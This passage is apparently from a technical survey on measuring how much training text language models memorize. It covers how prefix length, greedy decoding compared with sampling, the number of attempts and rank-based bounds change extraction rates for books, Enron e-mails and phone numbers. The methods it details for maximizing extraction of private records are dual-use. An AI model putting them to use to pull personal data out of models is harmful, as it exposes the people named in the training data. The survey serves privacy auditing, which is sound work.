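Cooper and colleagues tried a similar search on Llama 2 13B with a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training ended. They counted a prompt as successful if the target's tokens had an average probability of at least 90%. They found a successful prompt of 22 tokens for the 23-token sentence, and it contained several of the sentence's words. Some of the successes with famous quotations may also reflect the power of the search more than memorization. This weakens the multi-prefix result as a measure of memorization, but it still shows that a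 different prompt can produce text that the true prefix does not.

### An upper bound on attacks and a lower bound on memorization

Papers describe the same kind of result as both an upper and a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues presented their figure of at least 1% for GPT-J as a lower bound, while Nasr and colleagues cite rates of roughly 1% for many models as upper bounds. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different quantities:

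passages an attacker recovers ≤ passages the test finds ≤ passages the model has memorized.

If the test finds 130 passages in a sample of 10,000, the upper-bound claim is that an attacker would recover at most 130 of the sampled passages. The lower-bound claim is that the model has memorized at least 130 of them. The introduction to the paper by Nasr and colleagues calls the test's result an upper bound on all memorized training data, which blurs this distinction. Their later description of it as a bound on the strength of an attack fits the argument better.

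The inequality on the right is much more likely to hold. Failed tests can only make the count too low, and the count can be too high only if some matches are predictable text, which a tester can correct for. Carlini and colleagues made this correction by basing their 1% on passages that GPT-J could complete and a GPT-2 model trained on other data could not. The inequality on the left depends on all four assumptions about the attacker.

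A developer who reports that a model "memorizes 0.7% of its training data" has reported a minimum, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model has memorized little. Even so, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that a proper privacy audit probably has to prompt with training data, because no known method could find the less accessible memorized text without a long piece of the original.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

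The phrase "worst case" is similarly confusing. Carlini and colleagues use it in one part of their paper to describe true prefixes, which make favorable prompts, and in another to describe the heavily duplicated passages in their balanced sample.

A tester can choose the prompts and the data independently, for example by using true prefixes on a uniform sample or an attacker's prompts on heavily duplicated data. On the balanced sample, the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights completed 40% of passages, compared with 6% for a GPT-2 model of similar size that hadn't trained on the Pile. On the uniform sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only 7%, even with 950 tokens of context. Both experiments used true prefixes, so the large difference comes mainly from the data. The 40% is not the share of the training data that an attacker could obtain, because it was measured with true prefixes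 rather than an attacker's prompts, and on a sample with a higher proportion of duplicated text than the full training data.

Duplication also affects how much a tester can trust the upper bound. When a passage occurs hundreds of times, the tester tries only one of its many true prefixes, so a better prompt quite likely exists. An e-mail that occurs once has only one true prefix, and an outsider is less likely to think of a better prompt. Releasing such an e-mail might also do the most harm, but neither meaning of "worst case" includes harm.

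## Choosing the prefix length

Longer prefixes can raise a model's measured extraction rate even when the model, sample and scoring stay the same. Most tests use 50 tokens, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies with prefixes of 20 to 1,998 tokens. Rates measured at different lengths are not comparable, because each length assumes that the person typing the prompt knows a different amount of the text.

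### Why a longer prefix usually helps

Suppose the five-token phrase "at the end of the" occurs in 1,000 training documents and different text follows it each time. Even if a model had memorized all 1,000 documents perfectly, the phrase alone would not identify which one was being tested. If the model gave each continuation equal probability, the true suffix would have a probability of 0.1%. But a 50-token prefix ending in the same phrase may occur in only one of the documents, and the same model would then give the true suffix a probability close to 100%.

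The extra words help by ruling out other documents. Let p be the short prefix, s the suffix, and q the words that the tester adds in front of p. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(s | q, p) / Pr(s | p) = Pr(q | p, s) / Pr(q | p).

The right-hand side divides how often q comes before p when s follows by how often q comes before p overall. In the example, q always comes before p when s follows, but does so in only one of 1,000 documents overall. The ratio is therefore 1,000, and the probability of s rises from 0.1% to 100%.

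If the same suffix follows p almost everywhere, as in a software license, there is nothing to rule out and the ratio stays close to 1. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to make the related point that a suffix can be probable because the prefix points to it specifically or because it is common in general, as "John Doe" might be after "The murder was committed by". They tried prefixes of up to 400 tokens on an OPT model and a Llama model. Longer prefixes revealed more 50-token suffixes but helped less with four-token names such as "United States of America", which a model can often produce without a specific prompt.

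The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case the longer prefix makes the true suffix less likely. This happens when the added words are typical of documents in which p continues differently, as when the description of a dentist's waiting room comes before the Gretzky quotation.

Across a whole corpus, the gains should outweigh the losses. If a model's probabilities matched the training data exactly, the average logarithm of the ratio could not be negative, a standard result in information theory. Real models match it only approximately, so testers still have to measure the effect.

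### How much the rate rises

Carlini and colleagues made the first such measurement across a large training corpus. On their balanced sample, the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the prefix length, by about 10 percentage points for each doubling. They called this the discoverability phenomenon, meaning that some memorization becomes apparent only under certain conditions, such as a long enough prompt. They write in their introduction that longer context makes extraction "orders of magnitude easier", but on this sample the rate only doubled.

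Long prefixes have to come from long sequences, which might be easier to memorize for some other reason. A control experiment tested several prefix lengths on sequences of 100 to 500 tokens that all occurred equally often. At each prefix length, the model completed about the same share of long and short sequences, so the length of the prefix explains the rise in completions.

Longer context also makes text easier to predict, whether or not the model has memorized it. On the uniform sample, a GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile was nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prefixes as with 50-token ones. Part of the rise therefore comes from ordinary prediction, so a tester needs a control at every prefix length.

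These averages don't show whether a long enough prefix would eventually extract everything. Cooper and colleagues looked into this with four books from Books3, using prefixes of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens and always trying to extract the next 50. They ran the books through three Llama models with the same 0.1% threshold as in their main study. They chose the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them to very different degrees:

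- *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was almost fully covered at 50 tokens, so longer prefixes had little left to add.
- *We Were Eight Years in Power* had several memorized regions, some of them long. Longer prefixes revealed more, until most of the book was extractable, but some sections stayed out of reach at every length. One of these gaps ran for about 45,000 characters.
- *Beloved* had many short memorized stretches scattered through the text. Longer prefixes extracted more of it, but never the whole book.
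- *This Is How You Lose Her*, a story collection by Junot Díaz, yielded very little at any length.

Coverage began to level off for all four books as the prefixes grew. The researchers expect that prefixes longer than 800 tokens would extract somewhat more, with diminishing gains. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still failed on most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* with the longest prefixes. Coverage of a novel published after the models' training stayed at zero at every length, apart from the copyright notice, so a long prompt doesn't make a model produce text it wasn't trained on.

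The plateau is only a lower bound on memorization, since a suffix with a probability of one in a million counts as a failure here. Failure at every prefix length doesn't show that a passage was missing from the training data, since all four books were in it.

A very short prefix may be enough to extract a heavily memorized text. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from the first few words of its first chapter. Each correct word became part of the context for the next, so the model's own output served as a long prefix.

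The amount of memorized text in the prefix can also matter more than the prefix's total length. *Careless People*, a 2025 memoir about Facebook, quotes a 2016 post by Mark Zuckerberg about a rocket explosion. One 50-token prefix from the memoir consisted of narration that Llama 1 65B could not have seen, followed by only nine words of the post. The model still gave the exact next 50 tokens a probability of 13.5%.

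### When a longer prefix does not help

Developers usually cut their training text into sequences that fill the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The effect of a longer prefix can depend on where in the sequence it starts. Testers rarely know where the cuts were, so Xu and colleagues trained their own models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They mixed web text with public-domain books in sequences of 8,192 tokens and repeated some of the book sequences up to 128 times. They prompted the models with prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and used ROUGE-L to measure how much the output overlapped with the true continuation.

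For sequences that occurred 128 times, prefixes from the beginning of the sequence worked best when they were short. In the two smaller models, the overlap fell as the prefix grew, while in the largest it stayed high. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 sequences.

The pattern reversed when the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens into the sequence. Longer prefixes then helped a great deal, but they never worked as well as a prefix that started at the beginning. Xu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the first tokens in the context window to retrieve what follows.

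In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers trained new models on sequences whose first 4,000 tokens came from unrelated books, so that the repeated text always started in the middle. With 500-token prefixes from text repeated 128 times, the largest model's overlap score was 0.181, compared with 0.965 in the original setup and about 0.18 for two unrelated texts. Lengthening the prefix no longer made a difference.

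Another possible explanation for the decline in the smaller models is that the target text changed. Each longer prefix started at the same place and ended later, so the model had to produce a later part of the book. Keeping the suffix fixed and adding words in front of the prefix would isolate the effect of length. The sliding-window test on whole books comes close to this, because it covers nearly the same text at every prefix length.

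The effect of prefix length also varies with the task a model was fine-tuned on. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), memorization generally increased with prefix length for models fine-tuned on summarization and dialogue, but not consistently for those fine-tuned on sentiment classification, which had memorized little.

### Text in front of the prefix

In ordinary use, the prefix is rarely the whole prompt. A chat system may put instructions or documents retrieved from a database before it. The experiment by Satvaty and colleagues on 50,000 web passages also shows whether such text matters more for short prefixes than for long ones. They tested three instruction-tuned models with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, using each prefix alone, after the most closely related document in a collection of about 68,000, and after the least related one.

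The table shows how many 32-token suffixes were extractable from the prefix alone, at their usual threshold of about one in 9 million. The figure in brackets measures the overlap between this set and the set extractable when a related document came before the prefix. It is the number of suffixes in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 would mean that the document did not change which suffixes were extractable.

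| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 116 (0.72) | 384 (0.88) | 659 (0.91) |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 87 (0.68) | 325 (0.84) | 582 (0.91) |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 44 (0.73) | 285 (0.91) | 571 (0.95) |

Lengthening the prefix from 32 to 128 tokens multiplied the count by nearly 6 for Llama and by 13 for Falcon. The overlap also grew, so results with short prefixes depend more on the surrounding text. This fits the reasoning about documents above. When a short prefix leaves several continuations possible, other text in the prompt can affect which one the model produces, whereas a longer prefix has already determined the continuation.

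Suffixes far from the threshold almost never crossed it. In one exception, the 32-token prefix came from a spam page and ended with a sentence about "factors" from the Yellow Pages website. Given only this prefix, Llama assigned the true continuation a probability of about 6%. When a question about factor analysis, a statistical method, came before the prefix, the probability fell below one in a billion trillion.

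Because so many changes happen near the threshold, a tester should check whether a small difference between two prompts holds at other thresholds. Satvaty and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds from about one in 22,000 to one in 4 billion and found the same general pattern. Putting the prefix inside a chat template had a much larger effect than the documents did, substantially lowering measured memorization for every model and prefix length.

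### What the length assumes about an attacker

A test with a k-token prefix simulates someone who knows k consecutive tokens of a text exactly and wants the words that follow. The Pile averages about two tokens per word, so 450 tokens are about 225 words, or most of a double-spaced page.

The owner of a text, such as a novelist who suspects that a model has memorized her book, can easily try prefixes of any length. She already has the suffix and wants to find out what the model contains, so a success with a 450-token prefix is as informative to her as one with 50 tokens.

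A reader of a public page can also copy 450 tokens from it, but can usually read the rest of the page too. The reader learns something new from the model only if they can see the opening but not what follows, as on a news site that shows the first few paragraphs for free and charges for the rest.

A stranger who wants a private record doesn't have an exact 50-token prefix, let alone a 450-token one. Carlini and colleagues expected that an attacker would probably fail if extraction required an exact 100-token prompt. A stranger may be able to guess a long passage of standard wording, such as the confidentiality notice in a company's e-mails. But wording that a stranger can guess usually occurs in many documents, so it has many possible continuations, like the five-token phrase. The number of tokens is only a rough measure of the attacker's knowledge, because it doesn't measure how well those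 tokens identify the document.

Some people fall between these cases. A former employee may remember the opening of an internal memo, or a journalist may have one page of a leaked contract. A test with a prefix of 50 or 100 tokens is realistic for them if they have the exact wording.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could greatly reduce the risk of extraction by limiting how much text users can put in a prompt, at least until stronger attacks appeared. They cited reports that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduced memorized code mostly when the prompt already contained a long excerpt very similar to the training data. A limit would do little to protect a text like the first Harry Potter book, which can be extracted with a prompt of only a few words. It would also prevent people from using a model to summarize or edit long documents.

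### Reporting several lengths

Comparing models at a single prefix length can be misleading. Suppose one model completes 1% of passages when given 50 tokens and 1.2% when given 400, while another completes 0.5% and 3%. The first model appears to memorize more in the 50-token test, but someone with a long excerpt could recover far more from the second. Testers should report results as a curve over several lengths, such as 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, with the same suffixes and a control at each length.

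Researchers should also give the lengths in characters or words. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 50 tokens may be a longer excerpt for one model than for another.

The curve may hide passages that the model reproduces from a short prefix but not from a longer one. More and colleagues found such passages in their tests of Pythia. A tester can catch them by recording the result for every passage at every prefix length. The shortest prefix that works then shows how little of the passage someone would need to know to extract the rest.

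The main obstacle to testing several prefix lengths is computing time. Running *We Were Eight Years in Power* through Llama 3.1 70B took Cooper and colleagues about 1.5 hours with 50-token prefixes and about 13 hours with 800-token ones. A tester with limited resources could run the full sample at 50 tokens and a random subset at the other lengths.

### When the known tokens do not come first

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so the test has to supply the beginning of a passage. A diffusion language model instead starts from a text in which placeholders called masks hide some of the tokens, and it fills in the hidden tokens over several steps using the visible text on both sides.

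*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to these models. The tester can hide any set of tokens in a passage, and the passage counts as extractable if the model restores every hidden token exactly within n attempts with probability at least p. The ordinary prefix test is the special case where all the hidden tokens are at the end. The general version can also represent a situation where someone has a redacted document and knows the text before and after each gap.

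Carlini and colleagues had used an early version of this idea for T5, which also fills in missing words. They hid a random 15% of each 200-token sequence and left the other 170 tokens visible. A T5 model with 3 billion weights restored 3.5% of sequences that occurred 100 times in its training data. A GPT-Neo model of similar size reached 53.6% with 150-token prefixes, although the two models were trained on different data. A large number of known tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a high extraction rate.

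In a diffusion model, the number of steps matters too. The model chooses the tokens it fills in during one step independently, so none of them can help it predict the others. With more steps, the later tokens have more context. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order of filling, dividing the steps into smaller ones never lowers the probability of restoring the passage exactly. The proof assumes that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens less likely. This assumption is false for left-to-right models on some passages. The experiment that supports it for diffusion models reports a median over 200 cases, which could hide individual exceptions.

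Luo and colleagues also compared a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion weights and trained on the same data. They gave each model the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 e-mail addresses in the Enron collection. In 213 cases, the left-to-right model had at least a 50% chance of producing the exact address within 10,000 attempts. The diffusion model reached that level in only 16 cases, even when it filled in one token at a time. They note that the task resembles the left-to-right model's training, which may explain part of the gap. A diffusion model might recover more addresses if it also had the text after them, so a low rate on the prefix test is weak evidence that a redacted document would be safe.

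## Choosing how the model generates text, and how many attempts to count

In the standard test, the tester makes one attempt per passage with greedy decoding. Melis and colleagues consider it especially well suited to the test because a fixed prompt always gives the same result. But many products sample their outputs, and users can send the same prompt more than once. With the same model and passages, the measured rate can be several times the greedy rate or close to zero, depending on the sampling settings and how many attempts the tester counts.

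### How greedy decoding can miss the most probable text

Suppose a training document contains the words "Please contact Dana Whitfield", and the tester prompts the model with "Please contact". To keep the example simple, treat each word as one token and suppose the model computes these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Most likely word after it | Probability | Probability of both words |
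|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.55 | office | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Dana | 0.45 | Whitfield | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Greedy decoding picks "the" and then "office", so the test fails even though the true continuation is twice as probable as the one the model produced. Greedy decoding chooses each word before computing what could follow it, so the high probability of "Whitfield" after "Dana" doesn't affect the choice of the first word.

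*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls greedy decoding myopic and contrasts it with sampling from the model's full distribution, which produces each sequence with the probability the model assigns to it. In the example, about 44% of sampled outputs would be "Dana Whitfield".

Beam search is another way around the problem. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each one at every step, and retains those with the highest total probability. With two beams, the search keeps both "the" and "Dana" after the first step and finds "Dana Whitfield" after the second. On longer texts it can still miss the most probable sequence, because it may drop a sequence that starts with several unlikely words before reaching the likely words that follow.

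Carlini and colleagues used beam search in 2022 to check whether greedy decoding had distorted their results. With 100 beams, the extraction rate rose by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. The two methods gave the same output 45% of the time. Because the rate barely changed, most of the beam search outputs that differed presumably didn't match the training text either.

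They concluded that the decoding method does not significantly affect their results. Their check supports this for tests that look at one output per prompt, but they did not try random sampling. They wanted to find as much memorized text as possible, and earlier research had found that sampling makes a model's output more novel. That is a good reason not to rely on one random sample per prompt, but a weaker reason not to draw many, since one success is enough to reveal the passage.

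### Computing the suffix probability in one pass

A tester could measure how often sampling reproduces a suffix by prompting the model thousands of times and counting the matches. This is slow, and if the suffix appears once in a thousand attempts, even several thousand outputs give only a rough estimate.

A much faster method is possible because the tester already knows the suffix. The tester runs the model once over the prefix and suffix together. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the true text up to that point. The tester looks up the probability of each actual suffix token and multiplies these probabilities to get the suffix probability, p_z.

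In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the total back to a probability, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store.

Before multiplying the token probabilities, the tester adjusts them to match the chosen decoding method. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the suffix has probability zero if any true token falls outside the top 40. For a temperature T, the tester raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

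These adjustments don't require running the model again, so one pass gives the suffix probability for many sampling settings. The same pass also covers many ways of splitting the passage into prefix and suffix, since the tester can multiply the token probabilities over any stretch and treat the text before it as the prefix.

The same pass also shows whether greedy decoding would reproduce the suffix. It would do so exactly when every true token is the model's most probable choice, given the true text before it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses this fact to find every stretch of a document that greedy decoding would reproduce, without generating any text. Its method gives the model all the preceding text as a prefix, so its rates are not comparable with those from 50-token prefixes.

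Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation against real sampling. They took 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B and generated 1,000 outputs for each. The observed frequency of the true suffix matched the calculated probability.

### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, it fails with probability 1 − p_z. When the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

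1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ.

To find how many attempts are needed for a chance of at least p, set this expression to be at least p and rearrange it to (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

A simpler measure is the average number of attempts needed to generate the suffix, 1/p_z. But for a rare suffix, that many attempts give only about a 63% chance of generating it at least once. The table shows the number of attempts needed for different suffix probabilities.

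| Suffix probability | Average attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Hayes and colleagues base their definition on this formula. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if prompting the model n times with its true prefix produces the true suffix at least once with probability p or more. Under greedy decoding, p_z is always 0 or 1, so further attempts don't change the result.

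A test with given values of n and p amounts to a single threshold on the suffix probability. Solving the formula for p_z shows that a passage qualifies if

p_z ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

For example, requiring a 50% chance of generating the suffix at least once in ten attempts is equivalent to requiring a suffix probability of about 6.7% on each attempt. A tester who has the suffix probability of every passage can therefore calculate the extraction rate for any number of attempts. The greedy test gives only a yes or no for each passage, so the tester cannot make it stricter or more lenient afterward.

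### One second-ranked token

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B. Each of the first 36 tokens of the 50-token suffix was the most probable next token under the model, so greedy decoding reproduced them. The 37th was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding produced a different token, and the rest of its output drifted away from the original.

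If the model had received the correct token at that point, it would have ranked every remaining token of the suffix first. Greedy decoding with this prompt would never produce the whole suffix, but top-k sampling (k = 40) produces it with a probability of 16.2%. It appears after about 6 attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it.

Their other examples show that greedy decoding can miss an exact match by a small detail. In a Wikipedia entry on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori, it put him in the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. Sampling produced the exact original about 9% of the time.

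Another entry describes a Polish village that lies east of Sierakowice. Greedy decoding produces "south-west", while sampling produces the true suffix just under 10% of the time. Wikipedia has many entries on Polish villages that follow the same template, so a model could learn the wording from those and produce the correct direction by chance about one time in ten, without having memorized this entry. Counting more attempts allows more of these chance matches, which makes comparisons with text outside the training data more important.

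### Results for the Enron e-mails

Hayes and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 Enron e-mails, with the usual 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with greedy decoding and 9.04% with top-k sampling (k = 40) and an unlimited number of attempts. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The gap in percentage points grew with model size, although the ratio fell from about seven to about five.

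The researchers describe the maximum as a worst-case extraction rate, but it depends heavily on the choice of k. It is the share of suffixes with a probability above zero, however small, and some of those suffixes might need far more attempts than anyone could make. For Pythia 2.8B, about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes had a probability of exactly zero because at least one of their tokens was outside the top 40. If the researchers had sampled from the whole vocabulary, every suffix would have had a probability above zero and the maximum would have been 100%. The 9.04% maximum therefore doesn't measure the share of e-mails that the model has memorized or the share that a persistent user could obtain.

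The extraction rate is lower with sampling than with greedy decoding when few attempts are allowed and the required chance of success is high. For Pythia 2.8B, the sampling rate was close to zero with fewer than ten attempts and a high required chance. It approached 1.3% only after more than 17 attempts for a required chance of 50%, and after more than 169 for 99.9%.

Greedy decoding can give a higher rate than sampling because it always picks the top token, however probable that token is. Suppose every token in a 50-token suffix is the model's top choice, with a probability of 95%. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, but sampling reproduces it with a probability of only 0.95⁵⁰, or about one in 13 attempts. The greedy rate can therefore overstate how often ordinary users encounter memorized text, even though it understates how much they could obtain by trying repeatedly.

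The threshold formula gives a suffix probability of about 4% for both 17 and 169 attempts, so the two figures describe the same result. Roughly 1.3% of the e-mails have a suffix that Pythia 2.8B produces at least 4% of the time.

This equivalent threshold varies between models. When the required chance was 90%, Pythia 1B needed 150 attempts to exceed its greedy rate, which corresponds to a suffix probability of about 1.5%. Pythia 12B needed only 40, which corresponds to about 5.6%. Two models with the same greedy rate may therefore differ in how often they reproduce training text when sampled.

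Greedy decoding and sampling can rank two models differently. Of two models trained on the Pile, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, at 0.76%, but GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate for every number of attempts. This could happen if GPT-Neo more often ranked one or two true tokens second, as in the Pythia 12B example, while still giving the whole suffix a substantial probability. The greedy comparison also rests on few successes, since 0.76% of 10,000 e-mails is only 76.

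Duplication widens the gap between the two methods. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues chose phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile, using the text before each number as the prefix and the number itself as the suffix. Both rates rose with the number of repetitions, but the sampling rate rose faster.

In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap in a newer model, OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly, while at least 1.42% had a suffix probability of 0.1% or more.

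### Deciding how many attempts to count

Hayes and colleagues do not recommend values for n and p, because the right choice depends on the information at risk. A developer may accept that a model reproduces a common phrase within a few attempts, but not that it reveals someone's phone number.

For a phone number or credit card number, even a low chance of success can matter, because an attacker can often check the candidates elsewhere. The model then only has to produce the number once among many outputs. A tester could reflect this by combining a large n with a small p. A correct number among thousands of plausible alternatives is much less useful to someone who can't check them.

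A developer who limits queries per user can set n to that limit. The limit gives less protection when an attacker can open many accounts, so a cautious developer would set n higher.

The 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books requires high per-token probabilities, even though a suffix at that threshold would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of being generated at least once. A 50-token suffix reaches 0.1% only if its tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%. At most three tokens can have a probability as low as 10%, and if three do, the other 47 must be certain.

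The threshold also limits a suffix to nine tokens that differ from the model's top choice. A token that ranks second or lower has a probability of at most one half, so a suffix with ten of them would have a probability of at most 1/1,024, just below 0.1%.

### Choosing the sampling settings

Raising k in top-k sampling makes some suffixes possible by including tokens that previously had a probability of zero. It also takes a little probability away from the tokens that were already included, which makes other suffixes less likely.

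The best value of k therefore depends on the number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues tested several values for Pythia 2.8B on the Enron e-mails, requiring a 10% chance of extraction. With a single attempt, k = 2 gave a rate of about 1.5%, slightly above the greedy rate, while k = 40 and k = 80 gave rates below it. With more attempts, the rates for k = 40 and k = 80 rose above those for k = 2 and greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues saw similar patterns when they varied the temperature.

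They also tested nucleus sampling, which samples from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%. If the model gives one token a probability of 95%, the set contains only that token, so nucleus sampling picks it every time, just as greedy decoding would.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) examines this effect in two GPT-Neo models fine-tuned on a dataset with known numbers of duplicates. For strongly memorized text, nucleus sampling with a small share gave nearly the same results as greedy decoding. Larger shares reduced copying only modestly, and many outputs that were no longer exact copies still overlapped heavily with the original.

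A tester can calculate the rate for every setting from the same pass over the passage. Reporting several settings therefore takes little extra computation, and the tester doesn't have to guess which ones people will use.

### A bound based on token ranks

Liu and colleagues propose measuring the highest probability a suffix could have if someone chose the best k and temperature for every token. This measure doesn't depend on any particular choice of those settings.

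Each true token's rank, its position when the model's candidates are sorted from most to least probable, limits how probable temperature and top-k sampling can make it. If a true token has rank r, top-k sampling either removes it or keeps it along with the r − 1 tokens above it. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order, so each of those tokens remains at least as probable as the true one. Since the probabilities of these r tokens add up to at most one, the true token's probability is at most 1/r.

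Someone can get as close to this limit as they like by setting k = r, which removes every lower-ranked token, and then raising the temperature until the remaining r tokens are almost equally likely. For a token of rank 1, k = 1 gives a probability of exactly one. Multiplying over a suffix whose tokens have ranks r₁ to rₙ gives

p_z ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₙ.

In the Pythia 12B example, 49 tokens rank first and one ranks second, so the bound is 1/2. With a success rate of one half, five attempts would give a 97% chance of generating the suffix at least once. Ordinary top-k sampling needs 17 attempts for a 95% chance.

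The inequality is correct, but the paper's theorem states it as an equality, as though one choice of k and temperature could reach the bound for a whole suffix. In general, reaching the bound requires changing the settings from token to token. With k = 2 and a very high temperature throughout, each of the 50 tokens in the example would have a probability of about one half, so the whole suffix would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts.

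The formal proof also lets the temperature fall toward zero, which would concentrate the probability on the top-ranked token and make a token of rank 2 almost impossible to sample. This appears to be a slip, since the main text correctly raises the temperature instead. It does not affect the inequality.

More importantly, the bound applies only to sampling with top-k and temperature. Beam search can exceed it, although the paper describes it as an upper bound for any decoding configuration. In the Dana Whitfield example, "Dana" ranks second and "Whitfield" first, so the bound is 1/2, but beam search with two beams produces the name every time. Settings that change how tokens rank, such as a penalty for repeating words, can also exceed the bound.

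The bound also assumes a fixed prompt. Liu and colleagues considered this reasonable because prompts found by a computationally intensive search barely outperformed the true 50-token prefix in a test of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model on 200 suffixes from the Enron e-mails. Other studies have found individual passages where a different prompt works much better.

As the researchers acknowledge, a real attacker could not choose the settings this way, because doing so requires knowing the rank of each true token. In the Pythia 12B example, the attacker would have to know that the model's top choice was wrong at the 37th token of the suffix and right at every other token.

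### How loose the rank-based bound is

Liu and colleagues compared their rank-based measure with greedy decoding and top-k sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 900,000 overlapping 50-token stretches from the Pile's general web pages. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the share of extractable stretches leveled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts. The remaining stretches that the rank-based measure could count each contained at least one token outside the top 40. The value of k that gave the highest share depended on the number of attempts.

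The rank-based estimate was higher than the others overall, partly because it also used all the preceding text as the prefix. This result supports the claim that a test with fixed settings can miss suffixes that other settings would produce. It does not show that anyone could reach the rank-based estimate, because the method calculates probabilities under ideal settings rather than carrying out an attack.

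They express the difficulty of extraction as a number b, where 2ᵇ is the expected number of attempts. In the Pythia 12B example, b is 1 because a probability of one half means two attempts on average. For a whole collection, b depends on the passage that is easiest to extract, so b is zero if greedy decoding reproduces even one passage.

Another experiment tested models on BookSum, a collection of books. With a limit of b = 32, or about 4.3 billion attempts, 20% of the stretches of text counted as extractable from Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 0.4% for Tulu 3, a version of that model trained to follow instructions, after further training to discourage copying.

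The 20% is not an estimate of how much of these books the model has memorized, because a capable model might rank the words of an unfamiliar novel well enough to meet the limit. A 50-token suffix can meet it even if 20 of its tokens are only the model's third choice, as long as the other 30 are its first, since 3²⁰ is about 3.5 billion. The bound is more useful for identifying suffixes that are hard to extract. If a suffix needs many attempts even under ideal settings, no choice of k and temperature will make it easy to extract from that prefix.

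### Using another model to choose tokens

The attempts formula applies to someone who samples repeatedly without any information about which tokens are correct. A second model can provide some of that information. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) compares the probabilities from the model under test with those from a smaller reference model. If the larger model favors a token much more than the reference model does, this may be because it saw the token in that context during training.

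They used this comparison to guide decoding and recovered some suffixes that greedy decoding missed because one or two tokens were not the model's top choice. They call such text partially memorized. The suffixes were only 10 tokens long, so some may have been easy to predict without memorization, and the method did not recover every partially memorized suffix. But it makes a single attempt, so neither the greedy rate nor a count of repeated samples measures what it can recover.

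## Counting outputs that nearly match

The standard test requires an exact match, so counting more attempts doesn't help it detect near copies. If a model reproduces a 50-token paragraph with one comma missing, the test gives it the same score as unrelated text. That copy would be as useful as an exact one to someone looking for private information, and as objectionable to the paragraph's author.

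One example is the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that greedy decoding missed, which starts with "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues show in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* that Llama 1 13B's greedy output differed from the true suffix only at the end, where it had an ellipsis instead of a period.

Sometimes an output fails to match because the tester's copy contains a mistake. The Books3 file of the novel has the typo "whe Daisy", and Llama 2 70B continues that passage with the correct "when Daisy" about 63% of the time. Cooper and colleagues found that the model has no chance of reproducing the typo under top-k sampling (k = 40). The passage therefore fails the exact test no matter how many attempts the tester counts.

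### Measuring the distance between two texts

A near-verbatim rule accepts any output within a set distance of the true suffix. The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two texts of equal length have different tokens. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token.

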